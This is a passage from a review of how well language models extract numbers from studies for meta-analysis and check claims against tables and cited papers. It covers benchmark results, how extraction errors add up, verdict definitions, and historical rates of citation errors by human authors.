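Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, measured how performance changes as a model has to keep more facts together. They collected 52 papers from five fields, from civil engineering to medicine, and one expert recorded the correct answers. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL then answered the same requests about the papers. Tan and D'Souza scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The scores below are averages over both models, and over runs with one paper at a time and with all of a field's papers at once.

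| What the model had to return | F1 |
|---|---|
| Country of the study | 0.72 |
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| All variables | 0.44 |
| Pairs of predictor and outcome | 0.26 |
| Pairs with their statistical method | 0.21 |
| Pairs with method, conditions and effect size | 0.00 |

The zero in the last row is doubtful. Tan and D'Souza report in their error analysis that models recalled 45% of such records from papers with up to five of them and 32% from papers with more than 30, which is incompatible with an F1 of zero. The decline down the rest of the table is better evidence, and the errors behind it mostly involve confusing which variable or result is which. In 15.5% of the wrong pairs, the model had exactly swapped the predictor and the outcome. In 21.6% of the wrong records that included a method, the pair was real but the model had attached a method, effect size or condition from a different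 analysis. In the invented trial, swapping the two groups would turn a 30% fall in relapses into a 43% rise.

The models did worse when they received all of a field's papers at once. Qwen3-VL's average over all requests fell from 0.35 to 0.18, and GPT-5.2's from 0.28 to 0.24. A checker can avoid this problem by giving the model only the cited paper.

A checker's task is also easier because the claim indicates roughly which result to look for. Xie and colleagues tested this easier task on ten published reviews, giving each system the list of targets and the study texts. Two researchers had independently recorded the correct answers, agreeing on 97% of the 405 combinations of study and target. The studies reported results for 195 of these combinations, containing 828 numbers in total. MetaRigor, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, got 87.2% of these results completely right, and 85.4% of the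 results it returned were correct. Codex CLI, a general-purpose agent using the same model, scored 84.6% on both measures, so MetaRigor's elaborate procedure improved extraction by less than three percentage points.

With a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, MetaRigor's precision rose to 93.1% while its recall fell to 68.7%. This combination is better for checking claims, for the same reason that missing a table is better than corrupting one.

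Reading the table is now the smaller part of the problem, at least for trial reports. Pronesti and colleagues found that AutoForest's PDF converter got 97.8% of numeric table cells right, but only about 83% of the data AutoForest extracted was correct. Some of the gap may come from results that appear only in the text, but choosing the wrong result probably explains much of it. In one of their examples, a human expert working without AutoForest made this kind of mistake, taking numbers from the wrong results section.

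### Whether the errors change the conclusion

Extraction errors might do little harm if they cancelled out across many studies. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, tested this by redoing a published meta-analysis on intercropping, the practice of growing two crops together. The original authors had asked whether crops that overlap less in time make better use of land. They measured land use by the land-equivalent ratio:

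LER = (yield of crop 1 in the mixture / its yield alone) + (yield of crop 2 in the mixture / its yield alone)

A ratio above 1 means that the mixture uses land more efficiently. Calculating each ratio requires four yields from comparable plots, and a paper may report dozens of yields from different sites, years and fertiliser levels. This makes the ratio a hard test of whether a checker can tell which result a number belongs to.

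Lu and colleagues ran six models with freely available weights on 90 of the original papers, extracting up to 42 fields per record. They tested a single prompt, a two-stage workflow in which the model tagged the relevant passages and then built records from them, and a team of AI agents. The single prompt did best on average with every model, but the best combination of model and method reached only 0.577 on a score that, like F1, runs from 0 to 1. Some of the shortfall came from failed runs that produced no table, which counted as omissions.

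They then fitted the original statistical model to the extracted data. With human data from the same 90 papers, the ratio rose by 0.29 for each unit of separation in time (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.41). The single-prompt data gave a positive slope for all six models, and five of the slopes were statistically significant. Most were too steep, however, and the closest, 0.295, had a confidence interval that included zero. The single-prompt data would therefore have correctly shown that separation in time helps, but a checker could not have used them to verify the figure of 0.29.

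Huang and Lin (2026) reached a more favourable view of elaborate workflows in *LUMEN*. Their pipeline extracts data from each paper three times, attaches the supporting passages and uses a second model to settle disagreements. Across five medical reviews it produced 34 analyses with enough compatible data to pool, compared with 22 and 6 for two models that each read the papers once. One of the single readings reversed an effect, giving an odds ratio of 0.88 instead of 2.15. The single readings lost many analyses because a model copied each paper's own name for an outcome, so the software treated one outcome as several.

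The two findings are compatible because the extra stages did different things. Lu and colleagues examined eight papers closely and found that cutting a paper down to tagged passages could remove the context that identifies a number. LUMEN's three passes give it several attempts at the same record. Huang and Lin mainly counted how many analyses they could pool, and their check against published reviews covered only 13 outcomes. All 13 pooled effects pointed in the right direction, but that is a weak test of whether each number was right.

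### Models and human extractors

People make these mistakes too, so a fair test compares programs with people. The largest such test on studies of medical treatments ran inside six ongoing reviews. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary human extraction with extraction by Claude models that a person then verified. Across 9,341 items from 63 studies, the AI-assisted method was 91.0% accurate and the human method 89.0%. Major errors affected 2.5% of items with the AI-assisted method and 2.7% with the human method, and the most common error with both was missing an item. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

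The two methods gave matching answers for 77.2% of the items. If every item had a single correct answer, two methods that were 91% and 89% accurate would agree on at least 80%. The adjudicators must therefore have accepted different answers to some items. Descriptions of patients or treatments often have more than one acceptable answer, and counts of events less often do, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the numbers.

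Other comparisons found larger gaps, mostly because the human scores varied so much:

| Test | Material | People | AI alone | AI plus human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues | All items, 63 studies | 89.0% | n/a | 91.0% |
| *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* | 4,495 data points, 495 studies | 79.7% | 93.1% | n/a |
| Pronesti and colleagues | Outcome numbers, 56 studies | 45.8% | 82.5% | 90.2% |

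The second test evaluated otto-SR, an automated review system. Lin and Yeh note that a language model judged its answers, which may have favoured the system. In the AutoForest test, four medical experts averaged about 70 minutes per forest plot by hand and 30 with the program. Four people are too few to establish how accurate experts are, but the low score of 45.8% makes sense for a task that consisted entirely of finding the right outcome numbers.

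Models make more errors on outcome numbers than on background facts, according to studies that test the two separately. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, which covered 36 studies, three models gave error-free answers on 82% to 92% of background items. ChatGPT-4o, the weakest of the three, scored 82% on background items and 64% on outcome data. Prompts written for the particular task can help. In *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, models given such prompts retrieved up to 15% more of the relevant data from trial reports, particularly statistical results. These tests used models that are now old, and current ones probably make fewer errors.

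Models also tend to make mistakes when a paper doesn't report the result they are looking for. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found false answers for 5.2% of data points overall, and more often for items that the papers didn't report. A checker has this problem when a claim cites a paper that lacks the result, and it could easily use the trial's other relapse figures instead.

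### How errors add up

A calculation is only right if all the numbers in it are right. Suppose a claim depends on ten values, such as the four counts behind one result and the six numbers behind another. If a program gets each value right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is

0.98^10 = 0.817

or about 82%. With 90% accuracy per value, it is only 35%.

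Errors are rarely independent, so the share of records without errors depends on how the errors overlap. With ten values per record, each 98% accurate, 80% of records would be clean if no record had more than one error, and 98% would be clean if errors always occurred together. Assuming independence therefore gives a result close to the worst case for values this accurate.

MetaRigor's errors cluster strongly within results. Before its source check, which discards whole results and so would create some clustering by itself, the program got 91.8% of the 828 numbers right. If the errors had been independent, about 70% of the 195 results would have been completely right, but 89.2% were. When a program misses a result or picks the wrong row, it usually loses all four numbers.

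This clustering makes identity errors harder to detect. A misread digit is often inconsistent with the numbers around it. For example, if 21 relapses is misread as 27, the count no longer fits the printed p-value. But the numbers 18, 50, 25 and 50 are consistent with each other because they all come from one real result, so an arithmetic check won't show that it is the wrong result.

Clustering also affects how researchers should count errors. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a plan for testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials, treats 26 of its 70 items as dependent on others. If an extractor picks the wrong primary outcome, the timing and effect size recorded for it will be wrong too, but the researchers will count only the first error. This is a sensible way to measure how often an extractor makes a separate mistake, though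 a reader who needs the effect size will still get the wrong number.

Extracting all the data from a study involves so many items that some error is almost certain. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* tested AI-assisted extraction on health-economics studies. Accuracy averaged 73%, and no study was extracted without error. A checker can do better by extracting only the few values that a claim needs.

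A second extractor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two extractors that are each wrong on 5% of values would both be wrong on only 0.25% if their errors were independent. But language models may make the same mistakes. In *OpenExtract* (2026), two researchers and several models extracted 150 data points from ten papers, and the models tended to agree more with one another than with the researchers. The sample is small, and the researchers had discussed how to interpret the items, so their agreement with each other was probably higher than usual. Even so, if two models both choose the row for participants who completed the study, their agreement is weaker evidence that the row is right than it would be if their errors were independent. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, by Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, proposes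 pairing one person with one AI tool and having a second person settle the differences.

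## When a table supports a claim

Once a checker has found the right row, it still has to decide whether the row supports the sentence. In the invented trial, the row shows 21 relapses among 60 patients with the drug, 30 among 60 without it, and a p-value of 0.048. The sentence to check is that the drug "significantly cut relapses by 30%".

A table, read with its row labels, column headers, caption and notes, supports a claim if the claim must be true when the table is correct. It refutes the claim if the claim must be false. If the claim could be true or false, the correct verdict is "not enough evidence". *TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a large early dataset of statements about tables, omits that verdict because its annotators often confused it with "refuted".

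Under this definition, an incorrect table can support a false claim. The trial's p-value of 0.048 comes from an unlabelled one-sided test, but the table as printed still supports the word "significantly". Checking the table for errors is a separate step.

### Hard cases

Rounding can leave a claim undecided. If the trial paper had printed only "35%" and "50%" without the counts, the range of possible reductions would be wider than the 29.5% to 30.5% that a claim of "30%" covers. Under the strict definition, the table would then neither support nor refute the claim. Most readers would accept it anyway, and a checker can too if it accepts any claim whose range overlaps the table's. It will then also accept "28%" and "32%".

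"Nearly doubled" has no agreed meaning. If a share rises from 12% to 22%, the ratio is 1.83, or between 1.72 and 1.96 allowing for rounding. *SciLens* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking program that accepts loose words such as "around" and "slightly" only if the direction and size of the difference fit the table, but a language model decides what size fits. A written threshold, such as a ratio of at least 1.8, is just as arbitrary, but users can see and change it. That threshold wouldn't settle this example, because 1.8 falls inside the range that rounding allows.

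Writers also mix up relative and absolute changes. "The drug cut the risk of relapse by 15%" can be false as a relative change but true in percentage points, so a checker should report both readings. In machine learning papers, "%" often means points. *Table-Text Alignment* (Ho, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a study of which table cells justify a claim, quotes the sentence "It closely matches the performance of ORACLE with only 0.40% absolute difference". The table gives accuracies on three tasks, and 0.40 is not among them. It is the average gap, in points, between the "Ours" and "Oracle" columns. No other column gives 0.40, so a program could work out what "It" refers to by trying every column. But a program that keeps trying columns and formulas until one matches can find support for almost any number.

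A claim that a method is "the best of all" is false if any row in the table beats it, so Wang and colleagues' program strictly checks claims containing words like "all", "only" and "highest". The checker also needs information on whether higher or lower scores are better, which the table may not include. If two methods both score 84.2, the table can't support a claim that either is the sole best. A table compares only the methods in it, so it can't support a claim that one is "the best method for translation".

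"Significantly" can refer to a statistical test or just mean "considerably". One claim in the alignment study is that a summarising system performs "significantly" better. Ho and colleagues list it as ambiguous because the table has scores but no test. If the writer meant a statistical test, the right verdict is "not enough evidence". The relapse claim is easier to check because its table has a p-value.

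Some claims, such as those containing "by a large margin", depend on a judgement of taste. In *SciClaimEval*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) had annotators label such claims "subjectively supported", and included only claims that the evidence clearly supports. Chen and colleagues likewise rejected statements with vague words such as "might" and "few". Published accuracy figures are therefore little evidence of how well a checker handles such sentences. It is probably most useful for a checker to print the margin and let the reader decide.

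Other claims need a fact from outside the table. One claim in the alignment study is that a model without its graph attention module "gives 24.9 BLEU points". The table has a row for that model and the value 24.9, but the column header is just "B". A reader has to learn elsewhere in the paper that B stands for BLEU, a score for machine translation. For the competition built on SciClaimEval, Ho and colleagues count 545 claims out of 1,633, a third, that a reader can't understand without the preceding sentences or the full paper.

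### Asking a model for a verdict

The simplest method is to give a language model the table and the claim and ask whether the table supports the claim. For the relapse claim, a current model would almost certainly answer "supported". It might have computed 1 − 0.35/0.50, or it might have matched the 30 in the claim to the 30 in the table, although the first is a percentage and the second is a count of patients. The answer alone doesn't show which it did.

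The alignment study tested how often models that label a claim correctly also pick the right cells. Four researchers marked the smallest set of cells needed to judge each of 372 claims from computer science papers, and models then had to label the claims and list the cells. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the claims, labeled 88% correctly, but it gave both the right label and an F1 of at least 50% on the cells for only 30%. The test is harsh because two people marking the same claims reached an F1 of only 78% against each other, some claims have more than one valid set of cells, and models have little practice at answering with lists of row and column numbers. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o used the right cells, though the result doesn't prove that it used the wrong ones.

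Wording can also sway a model. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with freely available weights on claims with a single cautious word added, such as "approximately", running each model ten times on each claim. Accuracy hardly changed, but when the evidence refuted the claim, every model answered "supported" more often, by 1 to 4 percentage points. Rewriting the whole claim in a cautious tone raised the increase to between 2 and 9 points. Some of the increase is reasonable, since "approximately 30%" is easier to satisfy than "30%", but hedging a false number still makes it slightly more likely to pass the check.

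### Splitting the claim into parts

A checker can also break the sentence into small statements and look for the cells behind each one. The relapse claim has four:

| Part of the claim | Cells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison is between the drug and no treatment | Column headers | True |
| Fewer patients relapsed with the drug | 21 of 60, 30 of 60 | True |
| The reduction is 30% | 21 of 60, 30 of 60 | 1 − 0.35/0.50 = 0.30, true |
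| The difference is statistically significant | 0.048 | Below 0.05, true |

Wang and colleagues' program works this way. It separates the central parts of a claim from its background, such as an explanation of why a method works, and applies the rule

claim c is supported by evidence e ⇔ e makes every central part of c true

If the sentence said that the drug cut relapses by 30% "by calming inflammation", the program would probably treat the last three words as background and accept them, although the table doesn't show that they are true. It also returns "refuted" when the evidence for a central part of a claim is missing or unclear. This makes sense for the benchmark it was built for, which has only two verdicts, but a citation checker that followed the same rule would mark claims as wrong when the evidence was only missing or unclear.

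Splitting a claim can also lose the connections between its parts. For example, a careless split of "the drug cut relapses by 30% in patients under 40" gives "the drug cut relapses by 30%" and "the trial included patients under 40". Both parts can be true of a trial that reports no separate result for patients under 40, but such a trial doesn't support the original sentence.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with a single prompt to the same model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. They counted a claim as correctly judged only if the model accepted it beside the original table or figure and rejected it beside an edited copy. The single prompt scored 54.8% and their method scored 63.1%. Most of the gain came from figures, where it was 15.5 points, against 4.7 points for tables. The table gain may not come from splitting at all, since their method received tables as text where available, while the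 single prompt received only images.

### Writing a program

The third method turns the claim into code that computes the answer from the cells. In Python, the relapse claim could become this function, where `numbers` is a helper that extracts 21 and 60 from the cell "21 of 60":

```python
def drug_cut_relapses_by_30_percent(table):
    row = table.loc["Relapse"]
    drug, n_drug = numbers(row["Drug"])          # 21, 60
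    none, n_none = numbers(row["No treatment"])  # 30, 60
    cut = 1 - (drug / n_drug) / (none / n_none)  # 0.30
    return 0.295 <= cut <= 0.305 and float(row["p"]) < 0.05
```

When a table supports a claim, the checking program returns True. Anyone who reads code can see which cells it used and which rule it applied, and it will give the same answer every time.

The arithmetic is now reliable, but small coding choices can still cause errors. If the last line tested whether `cut` equals 0.3 exactly, the function would return False, because Python computes 1 − 0.7 as 0.30000000000000004. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, if the table stores the counts as whole numbers, many databases round 21/60 and 30/60 down to 0, and the calculation then divides zero by zero.

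A program may also check less than the sentence claims. If the model leaves out the p-value check, the function can still return True, and the reader may think it confirmed the word "significantly". The program may also read the wrong row, which makes its result unreliable even if the arithmetic is correct.

Another danger is that a model fits the program to the answer. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026), the researchers hide the cell values of statistical tables from a model while it writes one checking function per statement. The functions therefore have to work from the table's structure, and ordinary software runs them on the real numbers. Each function also prints a short reason for its verdict.

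A logic query does the same job in a smaller language. In the notation used by *Breaking the Chain* (2026), a study of whether models' answers follow from their intermediate steps, greater{A; B} means that A is larger than B. The last part of the relapse claim becomes greater{0.05; p}. In one version of the task, the model writes the query and then states its result. The stated result may not match what the query would return, so a checker should run the query itself.

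Researchers used programs to check claims before language models could write such programs. Chen and colleagues built about 50 functions, such as count, average and filter, and used words in the statement to choose among them, so that "more" triggered a comparison. A search then assembled every program that used all the numbers and names in the statement, and a neural network picked the most plausible one. In training, every program whose answer matched the label counted as a good example, and because there were only two labels, a nonsensical program had a fair chance of matching. This method was about as accurate as a direct verdict from a language model of the time, and both were far less accurate than people.

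The comparison is still close. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) tested all the approaches with the same models. These are the percentages of correct verdicts for Qwen3-32B on statements about Wikipedia tables (TabFact), public health tables (PubHealthTab) and tables from computer science papers (SciTab):

| Method | TabFact | PubHealthTab | SciTab |
|---|---|---|---|
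| Direct verdict | 64.1 | 84.4 | 52.9 |
| Reasoning in words, then a verdict | 84.5 | 88.3 | 66.4 |
| Reasoning with SQL queries | 86.4 | 87.8 | 61.5 |
| Python code | 85.9 | 85.6 | 58.0 |

Reasoning in words helps a lot. Compared with it, code scores a point or two higher on TabFact, where statements often involve counting rows, but five to eight points lower on SciTab, where the harder part is more often understanding the claim. Better instructions removed most of this loss. After an automatic search for better prompts, Python code reached 69.2% on SciTab and reasoning in words 68.8%. The model is from 2025, and newer ones write better code, but running code doesn't resolve what "it" refers to in a claim. It is sensible to have a language model identify the parts of the claim and the matching table cells, and to have code do the arithmetic and comparisons.

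### Datasets of claims and tables

| Dataset | Claims | Source of the tables | Who wrote the supported claims | How the refuted claims arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFact (2019) | 118,275 | Wikipedia | Paid online workers | Workers rewrote supported claims |
| SEM-TAB-FACTS (2021) | 5,715 | Journal articles | Paid online workers | Workers wrote them |
| SciTab (2023) | 1,224 | Computer science papers | The papers' authors | A language model wrote them |
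| SciAtomicBench (2025) | 2,568 | Computer science, medicine, materials science, finance | GPT-4o | GPT-4o altered claims |

TabFact established the task of checking whether a table supports a statement. Chen and colleagues paid workers 45 cents to write five simple statements about a table and 75 cents to write five that required counting, comparing or averaging. Five workers then relabelled each of 1,000 statements, with strong agreement. But the tables came from Wikipedia, where they are simpler than in papers, and the team removed the large and complicated ones.

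SEM-TAB-FACTS used tables from scientific articles and added the task of finding the relevant cells, but its claims were still simple sentences written for the dataset. SciTab was the first to use sentences from real papers, though only for its 457 supported claims. InstructGPT, an early language model from OpenAI, generated the 411 refuted claims and the 356 labelled "not enough evidence", and people checked them.

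Many real sentences were hard to check against their tables. For the alignment study, Ho and colleagues started from SciTab's 868 supported and refuted claims and kept 372. They discarded or revised claims that were unclear, malformed or impossible to judge from the table, and dropped others for technical reasons such as missing values. This screening seems to have a large effect on measured accuracy. In *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, was 55% accurate on the 868 claims. The same model was 88% accurate on a sample of the screened claims. The prompts differed too, but much of the gap probably comes from claims that no reader could judge with confidence.

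Zhang and colleagues built SciAtomicBench to cover more fields. They also trained small models to plan each check as a series of steps, each with its own cells, calculation and interim result. With only 350 training examples, all from computer science, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 63.1% to 85.7% on the finance claims, but only from 58.5% to 59.2% on SciTab. The gain on SciTab was probably smaller because GPT-4o wrote all of SciAtomicBench's claims under instructions to avoid vague wording, so the model learned to check clear sentences.

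### Why edited claims leak their answers

The refuted claims in most of these datasets are altered versions of true ones, and the changes leave traces in the wording. The easiest way to falsify "the drug cut relapses" is to write "the drug did not cut relapses". If "not" appears mostly in refuted claims, a model can learn to answer "refuted" whenever it sees the word, without looking at the table. To prevent this in TabFact, Chen and colleagues banned "not" and "never" and told workers to keep the style and length of the original. Supported and refuted statements in TabFact both average 13.8 words.

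These rules don't remove every clue. "The drug raised relapses by 30%" contains no suspicious word, but published trials seldom report such a result, so a model with general knowledge can guess that the claim is false. In SciTab, researchers wrote the supported claims and a language model wrote the refuted ones, so style alone may reveal the label. A system that uses such clues would do well on the benchmark but fail on real papers, where the same writers produce both true and false claims.

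Ho and colleagues avoided the problem in SciClaimEval by editing the evidence instead of the claim. For the relapse claim, they might change "21 of 60" to "28 of 60", which makes the reduction 6.7%. The same claim then appears once with the original table and once with the edited one, so its wording can't indicate the answer.

### SciClaimEval

The current version of SciClaimEval has 1,633 examples from 180 papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine. Software searched the papers for phrases such as "Table 1" and paired each sentence in the surrounding paragraph with that table or figure. Eleven graduate students and researchers then judged whether the evidence supported each sentence. If it clearly did, they edited the evidence until it no longer did, for example by changing values, swapping the names of rows or exchanging labels in a chart's legend. This produced 863 supported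 examples but only 770 refuted ones, because nobody found a sensible edit for 93 claims. Tables are the evidence in 987 examples and figures in the other 646.

The main measure is pair accuracy:

pair accuracy = claims judged correctly with both versions of the evidence / claims that have both versions

A system that always answers "supported" is right on about half of the examples, but its pair accuracy is zero. Tossing a coin for each example gives a pair accuracy of 25%. If a system's mistakes on the two versions are independent, its pair accuracy is roughly the square of its ordinary accuracy.

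SciClaimEval was the basis of a competition at NTCIR-19, a Japanese series of evaluation projects. Fourteen teams submitted 177 runs, and the organisers, Ho and colleagues, published the final leaderboard in August 2026. In the main task, a system receives one claim and one piece of evidence, as an image, and answers "supported" or "refuted". Selected results on the test set:

| Team | Used both versions of the evidence | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
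|---|---|---|---|
| SciTrue | Yes | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| Bonn-Juelich Informatics | Yes | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| Black Socks | Yes | 93.8% | 90.0% |
| TakasuLab | No | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| VerifyAI | No | 85.3% | 72.2% |
| Organisers' baseline | No | 79.4% | 61.1% |
| CAISALab | No | 60.8% | 26.9% |

The rules didn't forbid using both versions, and all six top teams did so. The organisers had hidden the field that links the two versions, but teams could match them because the claims were identical. Bao, Wang and colleagues (*SciTrue*, 2026) grouped the examples by claim text, had their models score how well each version supported the claim, and labelled the higher-scoring version "supported" and the other "refuted". If a model gives the original table 0.9 and the edited one 0.7, judging them separately would label both "supported" and get the pair wrong, while comparing the scores gets it right.

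On the development set, which teams used to build their systems, this step raised the pair accuracy of a group of three models from 72.2% to 93.5%. Without it, the models gave the same verdict to both versions in 96 of 352 pairs. They accepted both versions in 65 of those 96. Bonn-Juelich also had people review some of its answers, so its runs weren't fully automatic.

Someone checking a real paper has only one version of the table, so the relevant systems are those that judged each example separately. TakasuLab had the best test result among them, 73.8%, and used Python code to check the conditions that a program could verify. Writing programs does not guarantee success, since CAISALab tried queries in Prolog, a logic programming language, and scored barely above chance. On the development set, Claude Fable 5 reached 74.4% when judging one example at a time, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 70.2%.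 Bonn-Juelich reported 82.7% for its system without pairing, which suggests that an elaborate procedure can still improve a strong model's results.

Editing the evidence had closed one leak, but the layout of the data opened others. Bao and colleagues first got an implausible 99.4% for Fable 5 because their software had mistakenly used the hidden link between the versions. They also noticed that the development file always listed the supported version first, so a program that broke ties by position would gain points without reading anything.

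### What the scores predict

Pair accuracy makes models look worse than they are at judging a single claim. Fable 5's pair accuracy of 74.4% corresponds to a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 86.3%, or roughly one wrong verdict in seven. Four human annotators, judging 80 examples between them, did slightly better, averaging 87.9% on tables and 89.6% on figures. With so few examples, the difference between them and the model could easily be chance. Ho and colleagues' data suggest that the best models were already close to graduate students' performance on the task, although the researchers call it "far from solved". Newer models probably do better.

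Bao and colleagues argue that most of the remaining errors are not caused by the models. They are right about some, such as a pair in which the edit only made a p-value more significant, so the claim was still true. The organisers agreed to remove the clearest cases of this kind. Their larger category is less convincing. They call a swapped chart legend undetectable because the edited chart is internally consistent, but a system can check the claim against the chart without detecting the edit. If the legend now gives the higher curve to another method, the claim that the first method is better is false.

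The scores are a reasonable guide to one skill, which is telling whether a clear sentence fits a given table when a single cell may decide the answer. Real use differs in several ways:

- The benchmark supplies the right table, while a real checker must first find it.
- The annotators removed subjective and unclear sentences, which real papers contain in large numbers.
- Each claim comes from the same paper as its table and uses the same terms, but a writer citing someone else's paper usually rephrases the result.
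- Nearly half of the examples are refuted, so the scores don't show how many false alarms a checker would raise in papers where most claims are correct.

The errors in SciClaimEval, which come from altering the table beside a correct sentence, may also differ from those of a careless writer who misreads an intact table. Changing 21 to 28 leaves the p-value at 0.048, although 28 relapses against 30 would give a one-sided value of about 0.36, so a system could suspect the edited table without understanding the claim. There is no such clue when the mistake is in the sentence. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how often mismatches like theirs occur in published papers. In future editions they plan to hide the pairing, allow verdicts between "supported" and "refuted", and use cited papers as evidence, so that systems must search a whole paper before judging the claim.

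## Checking a sentence against the paper it cites

SciClaimEval gives a program the right table along with the claim. A program checking the sentence about relapses would, like a reader, have only the sentence and an entry in a reference list. It would have to get the paper and find the result in it, and if the writer cited several papers, it would also have to work out which one the number came from.

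### Finding the evidence

Sometimes the cited paper doesn't exist, because language models invent plausible references. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mentions a count of nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Looking up references in a database of papers catches most of the invented ones.

Even if the paper exists, the program may get only the abstract, because many publishers charge for the rest. An abstract can confirm a headline figure, but a figure missing from the abstract may still be in one of the paper's tables.

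A program that has the full text of a single paper can give all of it to a language model, as Skepthical does. If the evidence could be in any of many documents, the program has to search for it and may miss some. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on questions about the filings of American companies and investment managers. They cut 2,163 documents into 41,726 passages and allowed six keyword queries per question, each returning five passages. In a trial with standard queries, this found all the necessary passages for 57% of the questions, but for only 10% of those about a manager's three largest holdings. When a program searches this way and doesn't find a number, the number may still be in the documents.

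Sentences with several references need another step. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a test for deep research systems, teams of AI agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. A language model first copies out every passage in an agent's input that bears on the sentence. If these passages together don't support the sentence, the verdict is "hallucination". The test then discards passages that came without a citation and checks again. Finally, it keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. If the support disappears at this last step, the verdict is "insufficient citations", meaning the evidence exists but the sentence's references don't cover it. On 50 sentences, the test gave the same verdict as human annotators 76% of the time.

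This test pools a sentence's references, so it doesn't identify which one a reader should open. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests biomedical research agents, reports that some answers met its standard for grounding in evidence even though one of their citations led to the wrong paper. In 73% of these, another citation supported the answer. A pooled check would pass such an answer, but a reader who opened the wrong reference would find no support for it. It is better to check each reference separately and then all of them together, because two papers can jointly support a sentence that neither supports alone.

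### Four verdicts short of "supported"

| Verdict | When it applies | Example from the invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | The paper reports the result, and its value makes the claim false | "The drug cut relapses by 50%" |
| Not supported | The program read the whole paper and the result isn't in it | "The drug cut relapses by 30% in patients under 40" |
| Partly supported | The paper makes part of the claim true and doesn't cover the rest | "The drug cut relapses by 30% and shortened hospital stays" |
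| Could not be checked | The program couldn't get or read the part of the paper where the result might be | Any claim not settled by the abstract, if the program has only the abstract |

A writer should correct a number that the paper contradicts, look for another reference if the paper doesn't report the result, and get the paper if the program couldn't.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing deep research reports, includes the rules given to a model that checks citations. The model's verdicts are "supported", "partial", "contradicted", "insufficient material" and "not cited", and for the first three it must point to specific passages. It may not count a failed download or a result obtained under different conditions as a contradiction. It must preserve dates, denominators and qualifications. It may not treat search-result snippets as evidence or rely on an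 unverified PDF table alone for exact arithmetic.

The model separately checks whether the statement is true according to any source it has. Other sources can't improve the verdict on the citation, so a true sentence still fails the citation check if its reference doesn't support it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for the opposite case, where a sentence matches its source but the source is outdated or disputed.

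The CompareDR rules have no label for a paper that the program read in full but that doesn't report the result. Such a paper gets the same label, "insufficient material", as one the program couldn't open. The checking model also doesn't always follow the rules. In an audit, the CompareDR team found cases where it had lowered a score because a source was inaccessible.

Published error rates depend heavily on how partial support is counted. In OpenBioRQ, 28.1% of the citations that could be judged were "partial", and the benchmark's main error rate leaves them out. When a stricter judge had to answer yes or no for 25 of them, 10 became "no". Counting partial citations this way would raise the error rate to about 25%. Huang and colleagues use a stricter rule that labels a whole sentence "inconclusive" or "contradictory" if any part of it is.

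### How often human writers get it wrong

Medical researchers have measured errors of this kind since the 1980s by comparing statements in journal articles with their sources. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of references contained an error. They estimated that 11.9% of references had a major error, where the source didn't agree with the claim at all, and 11.5% had a minor one. Error rates in the individual studies ranged from 6.7% to 83%.

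Baethge and Jergas (2025) later repeated their review with 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, they estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong and 8.0% had major errors. These rates are lower than in the first review because the calculation changed, not because writers became more careful. Many of the older studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, which overstates the error rate because a paper often cites the same reference more than once. The researchers therefore estimated the number of quotations wherever a study hadn't reported it. With that correction, the original 28 studies give 17.0%, and the error rate shows no trend over about 40 years. Another recalculation, *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, arrived at 14.5%.

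The true rate may be somewhat higher than 17%. Studies that reported the actual number of quotations found errors in 21.5% of them, compared with 12.7% in studies where Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number. These figures cover all kinds of cited statements, not just numerical ones.

Many numerical slips are classed as minor errors. For example, one article referred to "42 patients" when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Judgements of minor errors are less reliable. Raters usually agreed well on whether a quotation was wrong, with an average kappa of 0.73 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But the one study in the 2015 review that measured agreement on minor errors separately found a kappa of 0.26.

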